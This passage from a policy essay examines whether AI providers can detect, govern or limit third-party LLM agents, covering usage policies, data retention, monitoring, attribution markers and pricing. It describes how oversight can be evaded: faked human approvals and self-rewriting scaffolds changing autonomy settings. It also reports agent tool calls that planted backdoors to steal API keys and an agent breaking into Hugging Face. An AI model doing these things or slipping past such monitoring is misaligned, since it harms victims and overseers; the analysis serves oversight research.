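Some comparisons still show large differences between scaffolds. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites scores for Claude Opus 4.5 on the original version of SWE-Bench Pro of 45.9% in a standard scaffold and 55.4% in Claude Code, and mentions differences of up to 48 points elsewhere. Liu and Han point out that most such figures come from single runs, and that repeated runs of an unchanged agent can differ by as much as 6 points. A poor connection between scaffold and test can also lower scores sharply. In one study Liu and Han cite, a scaffold scored 19.1% with a minimal adapter and 73.4% with a full one.

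The results for programming may not apply to other tasks. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) measures how similarly models rank under different scaffolds, with 1 meaning identical rankings. The figure was 0.85 on a test of reproducing scientific results and 0.15 on a test of using websites, with wide margins of error.

The objection is mostly right for coding agents built on current models, but that makes agents harder to prevent. If a loop with a single tool does about as well as a commercial product, customers who cannot use the product can get most of its performance by writing a short program.

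The objection does highlight that only the provider controls the model's training. A provider could leave long, unattended tasks out of training, or reserve its best model for agents it hosts itself. Either would probably hold back third-party agents more than a clause in a usage policy would. But the provider would also be selling API customers a worse programming model, and software engineering is a large part of what they use agents for.

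### Scaffolds that rewrite themselves

Customers do not have to improve the scaffold by hand. *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) describes a coding agent that edits its own code and tests whether the changes are improvements. It is named after the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself whenever it can prove that a change is an improvement.

It starts with one simple agent and keeps an archive of the agents descended from it. In each round, it picks a parent from the archive and asks it to modify its own tools, prompts or way of working. The new version then attempts a set of programming problems and joins the archive if it still works. Because the archive keeps more than the current best agent, an unpromising version can still have a good descendant.

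The share of SWE-bench problems solved rose from 20.0% to 50.0%. On Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages, it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The researchers used closed models through APIs, mainly Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the models' weights stayed the same. The gains came from changes such as better file-editing tools and a step in which the agent reviewed its own proposed solutions.

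These gains look less dramatic beside what people had already achieved. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent design, reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 49.0% in a scaffold designed by people. The comparison is rough, because the Darwin Gödel Machine's scores come from a subset of the problems, but it suggests that the system started with a poor scaffold and improved it into a good one. The survey also reports that replacing Claude 3.5 Sonnet with Claude Opus 4, a later model, raised the score to 73.2%.

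The Darwin Gödel Machine could not change the procedure that chose parents and managed the archive. Later systems have loosened such restrictions. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes Live-SWE-agent, which rewrites its tools during a task, and *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) mentions Hyperagents, in which the procedure for making modifications can itself be modified. All this editing happens in files on the customer's side, and the provider receives a series of requests to change some code.

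## The case for policing harmful use, not agent-building

Even if a provider cannot refuse agents without also refusing programmers who want help with their code, it can still set rules on what agents may do and who is responsible for the harm they cause. Most supporters of this third view would choose it even if a ban were practical, because they regard agents as legitimate products that sometimes go wrong. Such rules would do little to satisfy people who want fewer agents.

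### Who answers for an agent

OpenAI published an early version of the argument in 2023, in *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems* by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues. They treat a system as more agentic if it can pursue harder goals, work in more complex environments, cope better with surprises and operate with less supervision. They see no clear line between an agent and a model like GPT-4, so anyone who banned agents would have to decide where to draw one.

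They name three parties who share responsibility. The model developer trains the model, the system deployer builds and runs a product around it, and the user gives the product its goals. One company can have several of these roles. A customer who writes and runs the training-script agent is both deployer and user. The provider is the developer and also one of the deployers, because it serves the model through an API.

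Shavit and colleagues give the example of a shopping assistant. A user outside Japan asks it to buy supplies for a Japanese cheesecake, and it buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan, which the user notices too late to get a refund. The developer could have trained a more reliable model, the deployer could have required approval for purchases, the user could have done the shopping, and even the airline could have insisted on a human's consent. Since each of them can blame the others, Shavit and colleagues want at least one person or organisation to be accountable for every direct harm that would otherwise go uncompensated. Agreed standards for each party would show who had fallen short.

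Much of the work of making an agent safe falls to the customer who deploys it. The customer has to test whether the agent is reliable enough for its task, which is difficult because small errors accumulate. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time, with independent errors, will finish a hundred steps without a mistake only 37% of the time. The customer can also block dangerous actions, make the agent pause at intervals until a person reauthorises it, and give users a log of what it did.

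A second AI system can check an agent's actions. Using the same model for both may double the cost of running the agent, while a smaller model may miss problems. Shavit and colleagues expect price competition to tempt deployers to skimp on these checks. Blocking an agent from certain actions can also fail, because an agent that can send email might persuade a person to take those actions for it.

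They concede that these practices cannot fully mitigate the risks of existing systems, let alone catastrophic risks from advanced ones. Holding customers responsible therefore does little to address Bengio and colleagues' fear of agents that their owners can no longer correct.

### Making agents visible

To enforce rules about conduct, someone must be able to find out what an agent did. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) examines three ways to learn who uses agents, and where, why and how they use them.

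An agent identifier is a label attached to what an agent produces. On a request to a bank's computer, it could be a line of text at the top identifying the sender as an agent. The identifier could also link to an "agent card" listing the underlying model, the agent's goals and permissions, and the people and companies behind it. A regulator that heard an agent was running a financial scam could look up its card and ask the deployer to investigate or shut the agent down.

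Real-time monitoring lets the deployer block an agent's activity or pause the agent until the user confirms, much as a bank freezes an account when it suspects fraud. It works best for clear rules, such as a spending cap. It can also compare agents to detect possible collusion, such as many agents raising prices together, which would not be apparent from watching one agent alone.

Activity logs record some of an agent's inputs and outputs for later investigation. Chan and colleagues give the example of an agent that hires staff for a company over a long period. A bias in its choices might show up only after many decisions, when it would be hard to remove.

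The three measures are easiest to apply when one company runs the whole agent. On an ordinary API, the customer's software contacts the bank, so the customer can leave the identifier out. Chan and colleagues suggest that banks and other services could refuse requests that lack one. They admit that an agent might then use the bank's ordinary website and pass for a human, so risky actions might also need proof of a person's identity.

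Their proposals raise a privacy concern, which they discuss at some length. If agents take over people's correspondence, shopping and work, records of what the agents do will also document people's lives, and a few deployers would hold most of those records. Governments or the deployers could use them for surveillance. Business customers already pay for confidentiality, and some providers offer them APIs that keep no logs.

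Chan and colleagues reply that deployers should collect more data only where the risk is greater. Most outsiders would see only totals or anonymous records, and an investigator who wanted a named user's data would have to show a compelling need, perhaps to an independent adjudicator. They also note that monitoring does not require storage. A messaging service, for example, can delete a harmful message without keeping the conversation.

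This answer works well for monitoring but less well for logs. A large part of the reason for keeping logs is to investigate slow, diffuse harms like the hiring example, which may mean keeping records for years. A customer with a no-logging contract gives up that protection, at least on the provider's side. Chan and colleagues call for more research before anyone adopts the measures, and progress since then looks slow. *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance*, a paper from May 2026, argues that the structures needed to assign responsibility for agents are still missing.

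### The rules in force

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI forbids agents as such. The version of Anthropic's *Usage Policy* that took effect on 12 November 2026 makes users responsible for the agents they build or deploy, including what those agents do through tools, browsers and connected systems. *Claudes neue Usage Policy* (Cornelißen, 2026) explains to German product teams that they can't use the excuse that the agent acted on its own. Customers who use Anthropic's models through Amazon's or Google's cloud must follow the same policy.

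Anthropic illustrates the rules in a help article, *Using Agents According to Our Usage Policy*. Customers may not use agents to track people without notice or consent, build websites that imitate real ones, flood crisis helplines, rig online polls, or file abuse reports in bulk. They also may not have an agent use stored credentials to enter someone else's account without authorisation. Almost all of these acts would be objectionable if a person did them by hand, though some are only worth doing at machine speed.

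Some clauses in the main policy prohibit building tools, but they define those tools by their purpose. Customers may not create automated tools for breaking into many systems without authorisation, or improve the surveillance capabilities of tools meant for prohibited surveillance. Whether the training-script agent breaks the rules therefore depends on what the customer wants the model for.

Anthropic sets extra requirements for agents in eleven areas where their output could seriously affect someone, including medicine, credit, housing, employment and immigration status. Before a recommendation in one of these areas reaches the person concerned or decides their case, a qualified person must meaningfully review it and have the authority to change it. The reviewer needs relevant training or experience, and a licence if the law requires one. The person affected must also be told that AI was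 involved.

Anthropic requires a human reviewer for an agent that ranks job applicants, but not for one that applies a fixed formula without using judgement. It also waives the review, where the law allows, for some decisions wholly in the affected person's favour, which include paying an insurance claim in full but not in part.

The policy treats machines differently. If hardware acts on the model's output without human approval and could hurt someone, a qualified person must be able to watch it and stop it at any time. This covers equipment such as vehicles, industrial presses, drug pumps and fire alarms. Limits such as those on speed, force and dose must come from the equipment itself or from a controller that works independently of the model. The machine must also stop or hold a safe position if it loses its connection to Anthropic. This also keeps Anthropic from creating a hazard if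 it suspends the account of a customer whose robot is in motion.

Customers can avoid these requirements by having a qualified person review the commands before the machine carries them out. Household devices are exempt if they stay within the manufacturer's safety limits and could cause nothing worse than discomfort or inconvenience.

OpenAI's usage policy that took effect on 20 November 2026 has no separate clause on agents. It prohibits automating high-stakes actions, including decisions, transactions and submissions, in sensitive areas without human review. These areas resemble Anthropic's but also include critical infrastructure and the safety components of products. OpenAI does not require the reviewer to be qualified, but it separately requires a licensed professional to be involved in AI tools that give others tailored advice requiring a licence.

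OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) leave users responsible for the actions, purchases and oversight of agents that OpenAI itself runs. The company hosts the whole agent loop and could take on more of the oversight, so the terms evidently don't assign responsibility according to control.

OpenAI has brought back prior approval, but only for platforms that give other people direct access to its models. In 2021, it wanted to approve every application before public launch. Developers who only build the models into an application, such as an agent, can now start without asking permission, though OpenAI's rules bar them from training substitute models on its outputs.

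Google took a similar approach in the December 2024 version of its *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy*. The policy prohibited automated decisions that materially harm people's rights in fields such as employment and healthcare unless a human supervises them, but it did not ban agents.

### What changed at Anthropic in a year

Anthropic announced the previous version of its usage policy in August 2025. *Usage policy update* (2025) noted that Anthropic's models powered many of the leading coding agents, and named large-scale abuse, malware and cyberattacks as new dangers. In response, the company added a section on attacks against computer systems and published the first edition of the help article on agents. It also limited the high-risk requirements to consumer-facing products, excluding dealings between businesses.

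The 2026 text has no such limit and applies the duties to anyone who uses Anthropic's products to make a high-risk recommendation, so an employer that screens applicants internally is now clearly covered. According to Cornelißen, Anthropic says that the duties are unchanged and that the policy now states exactly when they apply. The rules on machines are new. Other changes loosened the policy. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers* that journalism is no longer on the high-risk list.

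Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) says that Claude had taken on longer and more independent work over the past year. The company responded with controls on physical effects and new examples, but set no limit on how long or how independently an agent may run. The third view recommends this approach, which is also the commercially convenient choice.

### What a provider can check

How much Anthropic's monitoring achieves depends on whether the evidence of a violation passes through the API.

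Some harmful use is visible in the request itself, such as a request to write a phishing message or a tool call that floods a helpline. But many prohibitions depend on whether the user has permission. A company may have an agent attack its own network to find weaknesses, and a criminal's agent might send nearly identical requests. For some of this security work, Anthropic asks users to apply to its Cyber Verification Program, so that someone can assess an application instead of relying on the customer's word.

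A provider that requires customers to disclose their use of AI could check compliance by opening a customer's public chatbot and looking for the notice. This would not work for a product used only inside a company.

Human review is much harder to verify. Suppose an agent ranks job applicants and the scaffold is supposed to show each ranking to a recruiter. The next request to the provider might include the word "approved", but the provider can't tell whether a recruiter spent ten minutes on the decision or a line of code added the word. An instant approval would look suspicious, but code can add a delay. In many products the ranking is the model's last output, and nothing about the review goes back to the provider.

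The provider also cannot see whether the reviewer is qualified. It could ask for records of how often reviewers changed a recommendation, and a firm whose recruiters had accepted ten thousand rankings in a row would need to explain why. But a dishonest firm could invent these records, and even real ones would not prove that anyone had read the rankings carefully.

The duties for machines leave even less trace in API traffic, which cannot show whether a robot has a working stop button. But they may be the easiest to verify in person, because an inspector can see whether the robot stops when someone presses the button or unplugs the network cable. Anthropic's policy does not provide for such visits, but it leaves existing machinery and medical-device law in place, and some of the authorities that enforce those laws inspect equipment.

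Outside inspection might help with software as well. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* proposes that an independent body issue certificates describing how an agent behaves and how much it does without its user. The paper distinguishes five roles for the user, from an operator who does most of the planning to an observer, and argues that developers can choose among them regardless of the model's ability. For example, a capable agent can still consult its user before every action. But for an API customer, this choice may be a single setting in the scaffold, which the customer can change after the inspection, or which a scaffold that rewrites itself might change without the customer asking.

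A duty may still have some effect even if nobody can verify compliance. Cornelißen warns product teams that clients and their own lawyers can now hold them to the written text. An established firm has reason to hire the reviewer, because after an accident it would struggle to explain why it didn't have one. A scammer has no such reason, so these clauses mostly improve the conduct of customers who were already fairly careful.

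### Whether a person should approve every action

A stricter rule would require human approval for everything an agent does. Anthropic argued against this in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* because it would cause friction without necessarily making agents safer. Anthropic would rather focus on whether people can notice trouble and step in. Its study found that experienced Claude Code users let the agent act without approval more often than beginners did, but also interrupted it more often. They seem to have moved from checking each step to watching for problems.

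Shavit and colleagues lend this some support. They note that a person who has to approve many actions must decide quickly and may lack the context to judge them, so approval can become a "rubber stamp". They suggest minimum review times as one possible remedy, but these would slow the agent further.

Critics could reply that people can't always monitor agents effectively. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) points out that an agent may act faster than a human could review, or explain itself so confidently that people stop questioning it. It argues that logs do not solve this unless someone in the organisation has a real duty to act on them. The habits of users who interrupt programming agents also reveal little about oversight of an agent that sends payments overnight, because those users are sitting in front of the agent and can usually undo its edits.

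*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) argues that the usual models of human oversight assume identifiable moments at which a person can intervene, and that highly autonomous systems may not offer any. It cites a group of researchers who met in 2025 and called for work on guardrails built in before deployment. Anthropic's independent limits on machines are a guardrail of this kind. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* cites other researchers who conclude that nobody should develop fully autonomous agents.

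A reasonable middle position is to require approval only for actions that look irreversible. Shavit and colleagues want approval for actions where a mistake would be serious, and think that actions people review only afterwards should be easier to reverse. In Anthropic's sample, 0.8% of tool calls looked irreversible, so this rule would interrupt an agent about once in every 125 actions, which few customers could call unworkable. Anthropic's objection to approving every action doesn't apply to this narrower rule, and its policy already has a similar rule for decisions about people's jobs, credit and health.

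But someone would have to decide which actions are irreversible, and in an ordinary API agent the customer makes that decision in the scaffold. Deleting a file is reversible if there is a backup, which the provider may not know about. A provider could enforce approval more reliably on agents it hosts by holding back the tool call until a person responds, but it still would not know who had approved it.

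## Whether a provider can see that a customer is running an agent

To enforce a rule about agents, a provider has to rely mostly on the text its customers send. That text usually makes it obvious that a program is using the model as an agent, but it is much weaker evidence of what the agent has done or whether anyone was supervising it.

### The training-script agent from the provider's side

The agent's first request contains its goal and its list of tools. The list is a strong sign of an agent, because someone who only wants advice about a script would not need to send one. By the fourth request, which includes the improved accuracy, an employee of the provider could reconstruct the whole job from the history that the scaffold sends with each request.

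But the employee would be taking the customer's word for it. The provider can't tell whether the script ran. The accuracy figures might come from a real run on a graphics chip, or from a test program that gives every model it tests the same invented figures. The provider also can't tell whether the customer read the edit before the scaffold applied it, or whether another company's model chose the strategy and this one only corrected the code.

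Chan and colleagues observe that the company serving a model can in principle see all of its inputs and outputs, whereas an outside service sees only the agent's interactions with that service. Agents can also start other agents, and Chan and colleagues knew of no method for detecting this. If the training-script agent launched a copy of itself to try a different edit, the provider would receive a second series of requests with its own goal and history, and perhaps only the account would link it to the first.

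### Anthropic's sample of tool calls

Anthropic's February 2026 study of agent autonomy shows how much a provider can learn from this evidence. The company drew 998,481 tool calls at random from its public API and had Claude assess each one, using the customer's standing instructions and the conversation up to that point as context.

They studied single calls because they had no reliable way to tell which requests belonged to the same agent. A firm may run thousands of agents at once from one account. A provider could link many requests because each normally begins with the text of the one before, but this fails when a scaffold shortens that history or hands part of the job to another agent. Some linking is evidently possible when customers want it, since Anthropic's *API and data retention* lists an optional diagnostic feature that briefly keeps a fingerprint of one request to compare with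 the next.

Claude gave each call two scores from 1 to 10, one for risk and one for autonomy. A risk score of 1 meant that the action would have no consequences if it went wrong, and a 10 meant that it could cause substantial harm. A low autonomy score meant that the agent seemed to be following explicit instructions, and a high score meant that it seemed to be operating independently. The researchers set no fixed criteria for the scores in between, so the scores are better for comparing actions than for judging a single action. They then grouped similar calls and averaged the scores in each group.

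Most of the actions were low-risk. Calls that sent meeting reminders averaged 7.6 for autonomy and 1.7 for risk, while calls that retrieved patients' medical records averaged 3.2 for autonomy and 4.4 for risk. Calls that planted backdoors for stealing API keys and disguised them as ordinary software features were among the riskiest, at 8.0 for autonomy and 6.0 for risk. Anthropic believes that many such thefts were tests of how models behave. It couldn't tell whether the financial trades that Claude ordered ever took place.

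In the study, about 80% of the calls came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a requirement for human approval, and a human appeared to be involved in some way in 73%. That second share was 87% for the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, and 67% for highly complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Anthropic suggests that approving each step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows, and that experienced users, who tend to give agents more independence, may also attempt harder tasks.

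The human-involvement figures are upper bounds because Claude sometimes reported a human where there was none, while the researchers' checks found that it was nearly always right when it reported no human. For example, an agent that moderates an online forum reads messages that people wrote, but none of those people is directing it. If *h* is the true share of calls with a human involved and *e* is the share of the remaining calls in which Claude wrongly reported one, the measured share is *h* + (1 − *h*)*e*. With a measured share of 73%, the true share would be 70% if *e* were 10%, and 61% if *e* were 30%. Anthropic expects the 80% figure to be too high for the same reason.

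These figures are upper bounds on the human involvement visible in the text. Someone may also review an agent's work after it leaves the API, which Anthropic acknowledges it would not see. The first error overstates supervision and the second understates it, and the study gives no way to tell which is larger, so the 73% is a poor guide to how many agents people supervise.

The sample also represents activity better than it represents customers, because an agent that makes a hundred calls was a hundred times as likely to appear in it as an agent that makes one. To protect privacy, the researchers left out groups with too few calls or customers, so an unusual use by a handful of people would not appear. That is sensible in a survey of ordinary use, but a provider looking for dangerous customers would be most interested in the cases it omits.

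Anthropic learned much more from Claude Code, its own coding agent, because it could follow each job from start to finish. The median turn, from the moment Claude started working until it stopped, lasted about 45 seconds. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the length that only one turn in a thousand exceeded rose from under 25 minutes to over 45. Users with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while those with 750 used it in over 40%. The more experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. Claude stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest.

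Anthropic could not measure run length or user experience for agents that customers had built themselves. The difference comes from who owns the scaffold, since the model was Anthropic's in both cases. A provider also gets the fuller view when it hosts the agent, and both Anthropic and OpenAI keep records of a hosted agent's work until the customer deletes them.

### Contracts and clouds that narrow the view

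All this assumes that the provider keeps the text long enough to study it. Many businesses pay for zero-data-retention contracts, under which the provider deletes a customer's prompts and the model's replies as soon as it has answered the request. By default, OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs, which may include prompts and replies, for up to 30 days. It grants zero retention only to customers it approves, and makes them responsible for ensuring that their users follow its policies.

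Under zero retention, a provider can still use software to examine a request as it passes through. Even a check that stores nothing afterwards could recognise the training-script agent from a single request and read what it had done so far. But the provider can no longer compare requests. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) explains that the company's existing checks for these customers assess each interaction separately, although some serious risks become visible only across several, as when people coordinate across accounts or an agent carries on after being told to stop.

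Anthropic has responded to the same problem more strictly. Since June 2026 it has required 30 days' data retention for its most capable models, Fable and Mythos. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* argues that the most sophisticated misuse can span many sessions and accounts, so checking each interaction and immediately discarding it is not enough. Eligible customers can still have zero retention for other models, though Anthropic may keep a session for up to two years if its systems flag a violation.

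Many customers objected to the new requirement, particularly in regulated industries, and Anthropic has partly relaxed it. Anthropic's *Covered Models* says that eligible firms can temporarily use the Fable models with zero retention for their own internal applications. The long-term replacement for this arrangement, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, lets a firm keep the logs in its own cloud storage while Anthropic's software searches them for signs of serious misuse. The software sends its warnings to the firm, and no Anthropic employee has to review them. This should work well when a thief has stolen a bank's credentials, because the bank wants to know. It offers less protection when the firm itself is misusing the models, although Anthropic still runs real-time checks on these customers and can take enforcement action against them.

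OpenAI's counterpart, Private Safety Processing, also examines related interactions together and can leave the content in storage that the customer controls. OpenAI's staff learn only the type and severity of a suspected problem, but the customer can share more to support an appeal. OpenAI also reserves the right, after written notice, to withdraw zero retention from a particular customer for particular models. Its staff can then read the content that its classifiers flag if they need to investigate or prevent a severe risk.

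When a developer sells access to its model through a cloud platform, the cloud company holds the evidence that a customer is running an agent. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, sells access to models from several developers through a service called Bedrock. The developers can't enter the accounts in which Bedrock runs their models, according to AWS's *Does Amazon Bedrock share input and output data with model providers*. When Fable 5 came out in June, AWS told customers to allow their data to be shared with Anthropic, but according to AWS's *Data retention*, it now keeps the Fable traffic itself, does the human review that Anthropic requires, and shares none of the content with Anthropic.

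Google's terms seem to have changed in the same way. In July, Google Cloud required customers of Fable 5 to share their data with Anthropic for abuse monitoring, but by October Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* stated that the retained data stays in Google's cloud. On Microsoft's platform, by contrast, Microsoft says that Anthropic runs the model and processes the data itself, so a developer that sells through a cloud company can still see how customers use its model.

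For OpenAI's closed models, AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* provides for keeping only the traffic that a classifier has flagged. The main arrangements in November 2026 were these:

| Model and route | What the host keeps | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Fable and Mythos models, Anthropic's own API | All prompts and replies, for at least 30 days | Anthropic |
| Other Claude models, Anthropic's API with zero retention | Nothing, unless flagged | Anthropic, if flagged |
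| Fable models on Bedrock | All prompts and replies, for up to 30 days | AWS |
| Claude Opus 4.8 on Bedrock | Nothing | Nobody |
| OpenAI's closed models on Bedrock | Flagged traffic, for up to 30 days | AWS |
| OpenAI's API, standard terms | Abuse logs, for up to 30 days | OpenAI |
| OpenAI's API with zero retention | Nothing, apart from images suspected of showing child sexual abuse | OpenAI, for those images |

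Eligible customers can get exceptions to several of these, including zero retention for the Fable models on Bedrock until 31 December 2026.

The providers thus keep more of the evidence for their newest models than for older ones. This makes sense if the newest models are the most dangerous, but a customer can build an agent on either kind. When a firm uses Claude through both Bedrock and Anthropic's own API, neither AWS nor Anthropic has a complete record of the firm's use.

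### False alarms

Even a provider with complete logs has to find a few harmful accounts among many ordinary ones. Suppose it has a million accounts, 100 of which run harmful agents, and its detector catches 95% of the harmful accounts and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others. It would flag 95 harmful accounts and about 1,000 ordinary ones. These figures are invented and rather optimistic about the detector's accuracy.

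The detector flags 95 of the 100 harmful accounts. It also flags 0.1% of the 999,900 harmless accounts, which is about 1,000. Fewer than 9% of the flagged accounts are therefore harmful, so a provider that closed all of them would mostly cut off harmless customers.

In general, if a share *p* of accounts is harmful, the detector catches a share *s* of them and it wrongly flags a share *f* of the rest, then the proportion of flags that are correct is

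*ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

When *p* is very small, raising *s* from 95% to 100% hardly changes the result, but lowering *f* changes it a lot. For nine in ten flags to be correct in this example, the detector could wrongly flag only about one in 95,000 harmless accounts, roughly a hundredth of the assumed rate.

The result is quite different for a provider that wants to find agents of every kind, because agents are common. If 300,000 of the million accounts ran agents, a detector with the same error rates would find 285,000 of them and wrongly flag 700 other accounts. So detection is easiest for the most ambitious of the three aims, stopping all agents. The obstacle to that aim is having to refuse so many customers.

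A narrower policy could still work with a thousand false alarms. If a reviewer spent half an hour on each of the 1,095 flags, the work would take about 550 hours, or 14 weeks for one person, which a large company could easily manage. But the reviewer needs information that the detector didn't have, such as whether a network's owner agreed to an attack on it, and may have to ask to see a contract. Reviewers at OpenAI who see only the type and severity of an alert would depend even more on what the customer chose to send them.

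Behaviour over time can supply some of the missing information. It can help a provider distinguish an account that attacks one practice server, as a student might, from one that attacks forty companies in a week. This is the best argument for keeping logs, because a provider probably couldn't get the same information from separate requests, even with a very good classifier.

### Tracing an agent from the harm it does

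A provider could also wait for a victim to complain and then look for the agent responsible. Chocron and colleagues point out that the evidence is split between the victim and the provider. The victim of an automated scam has the messages but doesn't know which company's model wrote them or which account paid for it. The provider has the account and the model's side of the conversation, but no reason to pick it out from millions of others. In 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and each company began investigating its own half of the incident before they realized the halves were connected.

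Investigators can join the halves by hand, using platform records, payment trails and court orders, but each case takes a separate effort across several organisations. Chocron and colleagues propose a quicker procedure:

1. A victim reports the agent to an authorised body, such as the police or a platform's abuse team.
2. That body places distinctive content where the agent will read it, and notes the time.
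3. It gives each provider a description of the content and a narrow period to search.
4. The provider searches its logs for that period and produces a ranked list of matching sessions, each tied to an account.

The provider can then act against the account, or hand over the account's details if the law requires it. The authorised body never sees other customers' conversations, and ordinary customers don't have to register their agents in advance.

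The simplest marker is an unusual string of characters, such as an invented reference number in a reply to a scammer. When the scammer's agent sends the reply to its model, the number goes into the provider's log, where an ordinary text search will find it. The researchers recovered every reference code they put into a conversation, and every random identifier they planted in web servers' replies to a hacking agent. Markers on web pages were harder to recover, because many agents strip or summarise a page before passing it to the model. How often these markers got through depended on their position, and the best-placed visible ones reached the model more than 60% of the time even when another language model had extracted the content first.

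Because ordinary summarising can remove an exact string, Chocron and colleagues also tested markers that consist of meaning or style, such as a caller's mood or the layout of a page. One such feature is useless by itself, since many callers are angry. The authorised body therefore picks several at random from a long list, and the provider looks for sessions that contain enough of them. With five features, the results were as follows:

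| Type of agent | Features needed for a match | Marked sessions found | Unmarked sessions wrongly matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading web pages | 4 of 5 | 96.9% | 10.6% |
| Conversing with people | 3 of 5 | 96.4% | 1.5% |
| Hacking practice websites | 4 of 5 | 96.4% | 3.6% |

The base-rate problem also applies here, though less severely. If 10,000 conversations took place during the period searched, a false-match rate of 1.5% would produce about 150 false matches alongside the right one. One remedy is to require more features to match. For web pages, requiring all five cut false matches to 2.0%, but the search then found only 86.3% of the marked pages. Another is to mark a second exchange with the same agent and keep only the accounts that matched both times. If the errors were independent, this would leave about two innocent accounts out of 10,000 and miss about 7% of the agents.

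The experiments did not closely match real use. A language model wrote the conversations, the web pages came from an archive, and the hacking agent worked on fifteen practice problems. The false-match rate for that agent comes from only 150 sessions. In the web and hacking tests, the marked examples were longer than the unmarked ones, so the extra text may explain some of the method's apparent success. These rates are for operators who did not try to avoid being traced, and the method found fewer of those who did.

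The procedure searches logs, so it depends on the contracts described above. If a customer had true zero retention, there would be nothing to search. For Fable models on Bedrock, the request would have to go to AWS. If the customer held the logs in its own storage, the search might have to run there, but Chocron and colleagues assume that the provider can keep the request secret from the firm under investigation. They also assume that the log shows which requests belong to the same session, which Anthropic could not reliably determine for its API. That matters little for an exact code, which can fit in one request, but a set of features may be spread over many requests.

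The procedure also cannot reach every agent on a hosted model. The authorised body must be able to put something in front of the agent, which is easy if the agent answers messages and difficult if it chooses its own targets. The training-script agent reads only its owner's files and contacts nobody, so no outsider could mark what it reads and no victim would report it. The same is true of an agent doing private AI research, which may be the most important kind for people worried about self-improving AI. Attribution is a promising way to find who is responsible for agents that harm strangers, but it does almost nothing to stop agents in general.

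### A measurement that would settle the question

Anthropic's study describes what agents appear to be doing. A blind trial could test how often such descriptions are right by comparing them with known facts. With a provider's consent, an independent body would open several hundred accounts without telling the staff who monitor traffic which ones they were. People would type the requests on some accounts. A second group of accounts would run harmless agents, some with a person approving each step, and a third would run agents that attacked the testers' own computers.

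The monitoring staff would then report which accounts ran agents, which requests belonged to the same agent, where a person was in charge, and which agents were harmful. Repeating the trial under standard terms, under zero retention, and through each cloud platform would show how much each arrangement reduces detection.

A few hundred accounts would be too few to measure rare false alarms. Testers would have to run the detector on about 285,000 harmless accounts, without a single false alarm, to show with 95% confidence that its error rate was below about one in 95,000, the rate needed in the example above. It would be more practical to fully investigate a random sample of the accounts that the detector flags in real traffic. The investigators would need the customers' own records of what their agents did, because the provider has no record of actions taken outside the API.

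## Whether rate limits, prices and client rules hold back third-party agents

Providers can't see everything an agent does, but they can count the tokens it uses. Rate limits and prices apply to every request regardless of its purpose, so they affect even customers who conceal what they are doing. Providers also restrict which software may use their cheaper plans, and these client rules have caused most of the public disputes over third-party agents.

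### What a busy agent uses

An agent that sends a model 50,000 tokens every ten seconds, day and night, uses 300,000 tokens a minute and 432 million a day. The history of a long programming task easily reaches 50,000 tokens, but few agents make calls that often without a break, so this is a heavy user.

Anthropic sorts API customers into tiers by their history of use. According to Anthropic's *Rate limits*, a customer in Start, the lowest standard tier, can send 500,000 input tokens a minute to Claude Fable 5.2, while a customer in Scale, the highest, can send 4 million. The agent therefore fits within Start, and Scale has room for 13 like it. Anthropic also caps requests, but the agent makes only six a minute, far below Start's limit of 4,000.

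The bill is a bigger obstacle. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* gives prices of $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. If each reply is 1,000 tokens long, the agent costs $3,456 a day for input and $346 for output, or about $3,800 a day. A Start account can spend only $500 a month, so the agent would stop after a little over three hours and could not resume until the next month unless Anthropic raised the account's limit. A Scale account's cap of $200,000 a month would allow one such agent but not two.

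### The effect of caching

A scaffold resends the history with each request. Providers can cache this history, which means storing its processed form and charging much less to read it again. Reading cached text with Fable 5.2 costs $0.20 per million tokens, a fortieth of the normal input price. Storing new text for five minutes costs a quarter more than the normal price, according to Anthropic's *Pricing*.

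If 48,000 of the 50,000 tokens in each request are in the cache and 2,000 are new, the agent pays about $83 a day for cached text, $173 for new text and $346 for output. The total is about $600, less than a sixth of the cost without caching. (This leaves out the cost of storing the history again whenever the scaffold shortens it, which is at most 50 cents each time.)

Cached text does not count towards Anthropic's input limit, so the output limit becomes the tighter one, at 100,000 tokens a minute for Start and 800,000 for Scale.

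| The example agent on Claude Fable 5.2 | Without caching | With caching |
|---|---|---|
| Cost per day | $3,802 | $601 |
| Running time before it reaches Start's monthly spending cap | 3 hours | 20 hours |
| Agents that fit within Start's rate limits | 1 | 16 |
| Agents that fit within Scale's rate limits | 13 | 133 |
| Agents that Scale's spending cap can fund all month | 1 | 11 |

The spending caps are therefore much more restrictive than the rate limits.

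OpenAI's figures are similar. At the prices in OpenAI's *Flagship models*, running the same agent on GPT-6.2 Astra with caching would cost about $680 a day. For the previous model, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists limits of 1 million tokens a minute in the lowest paid tier and 40 million in the highest. The first limit is enough for three such agents and the second for about 130, even if cached tokens count fully toward the limits.

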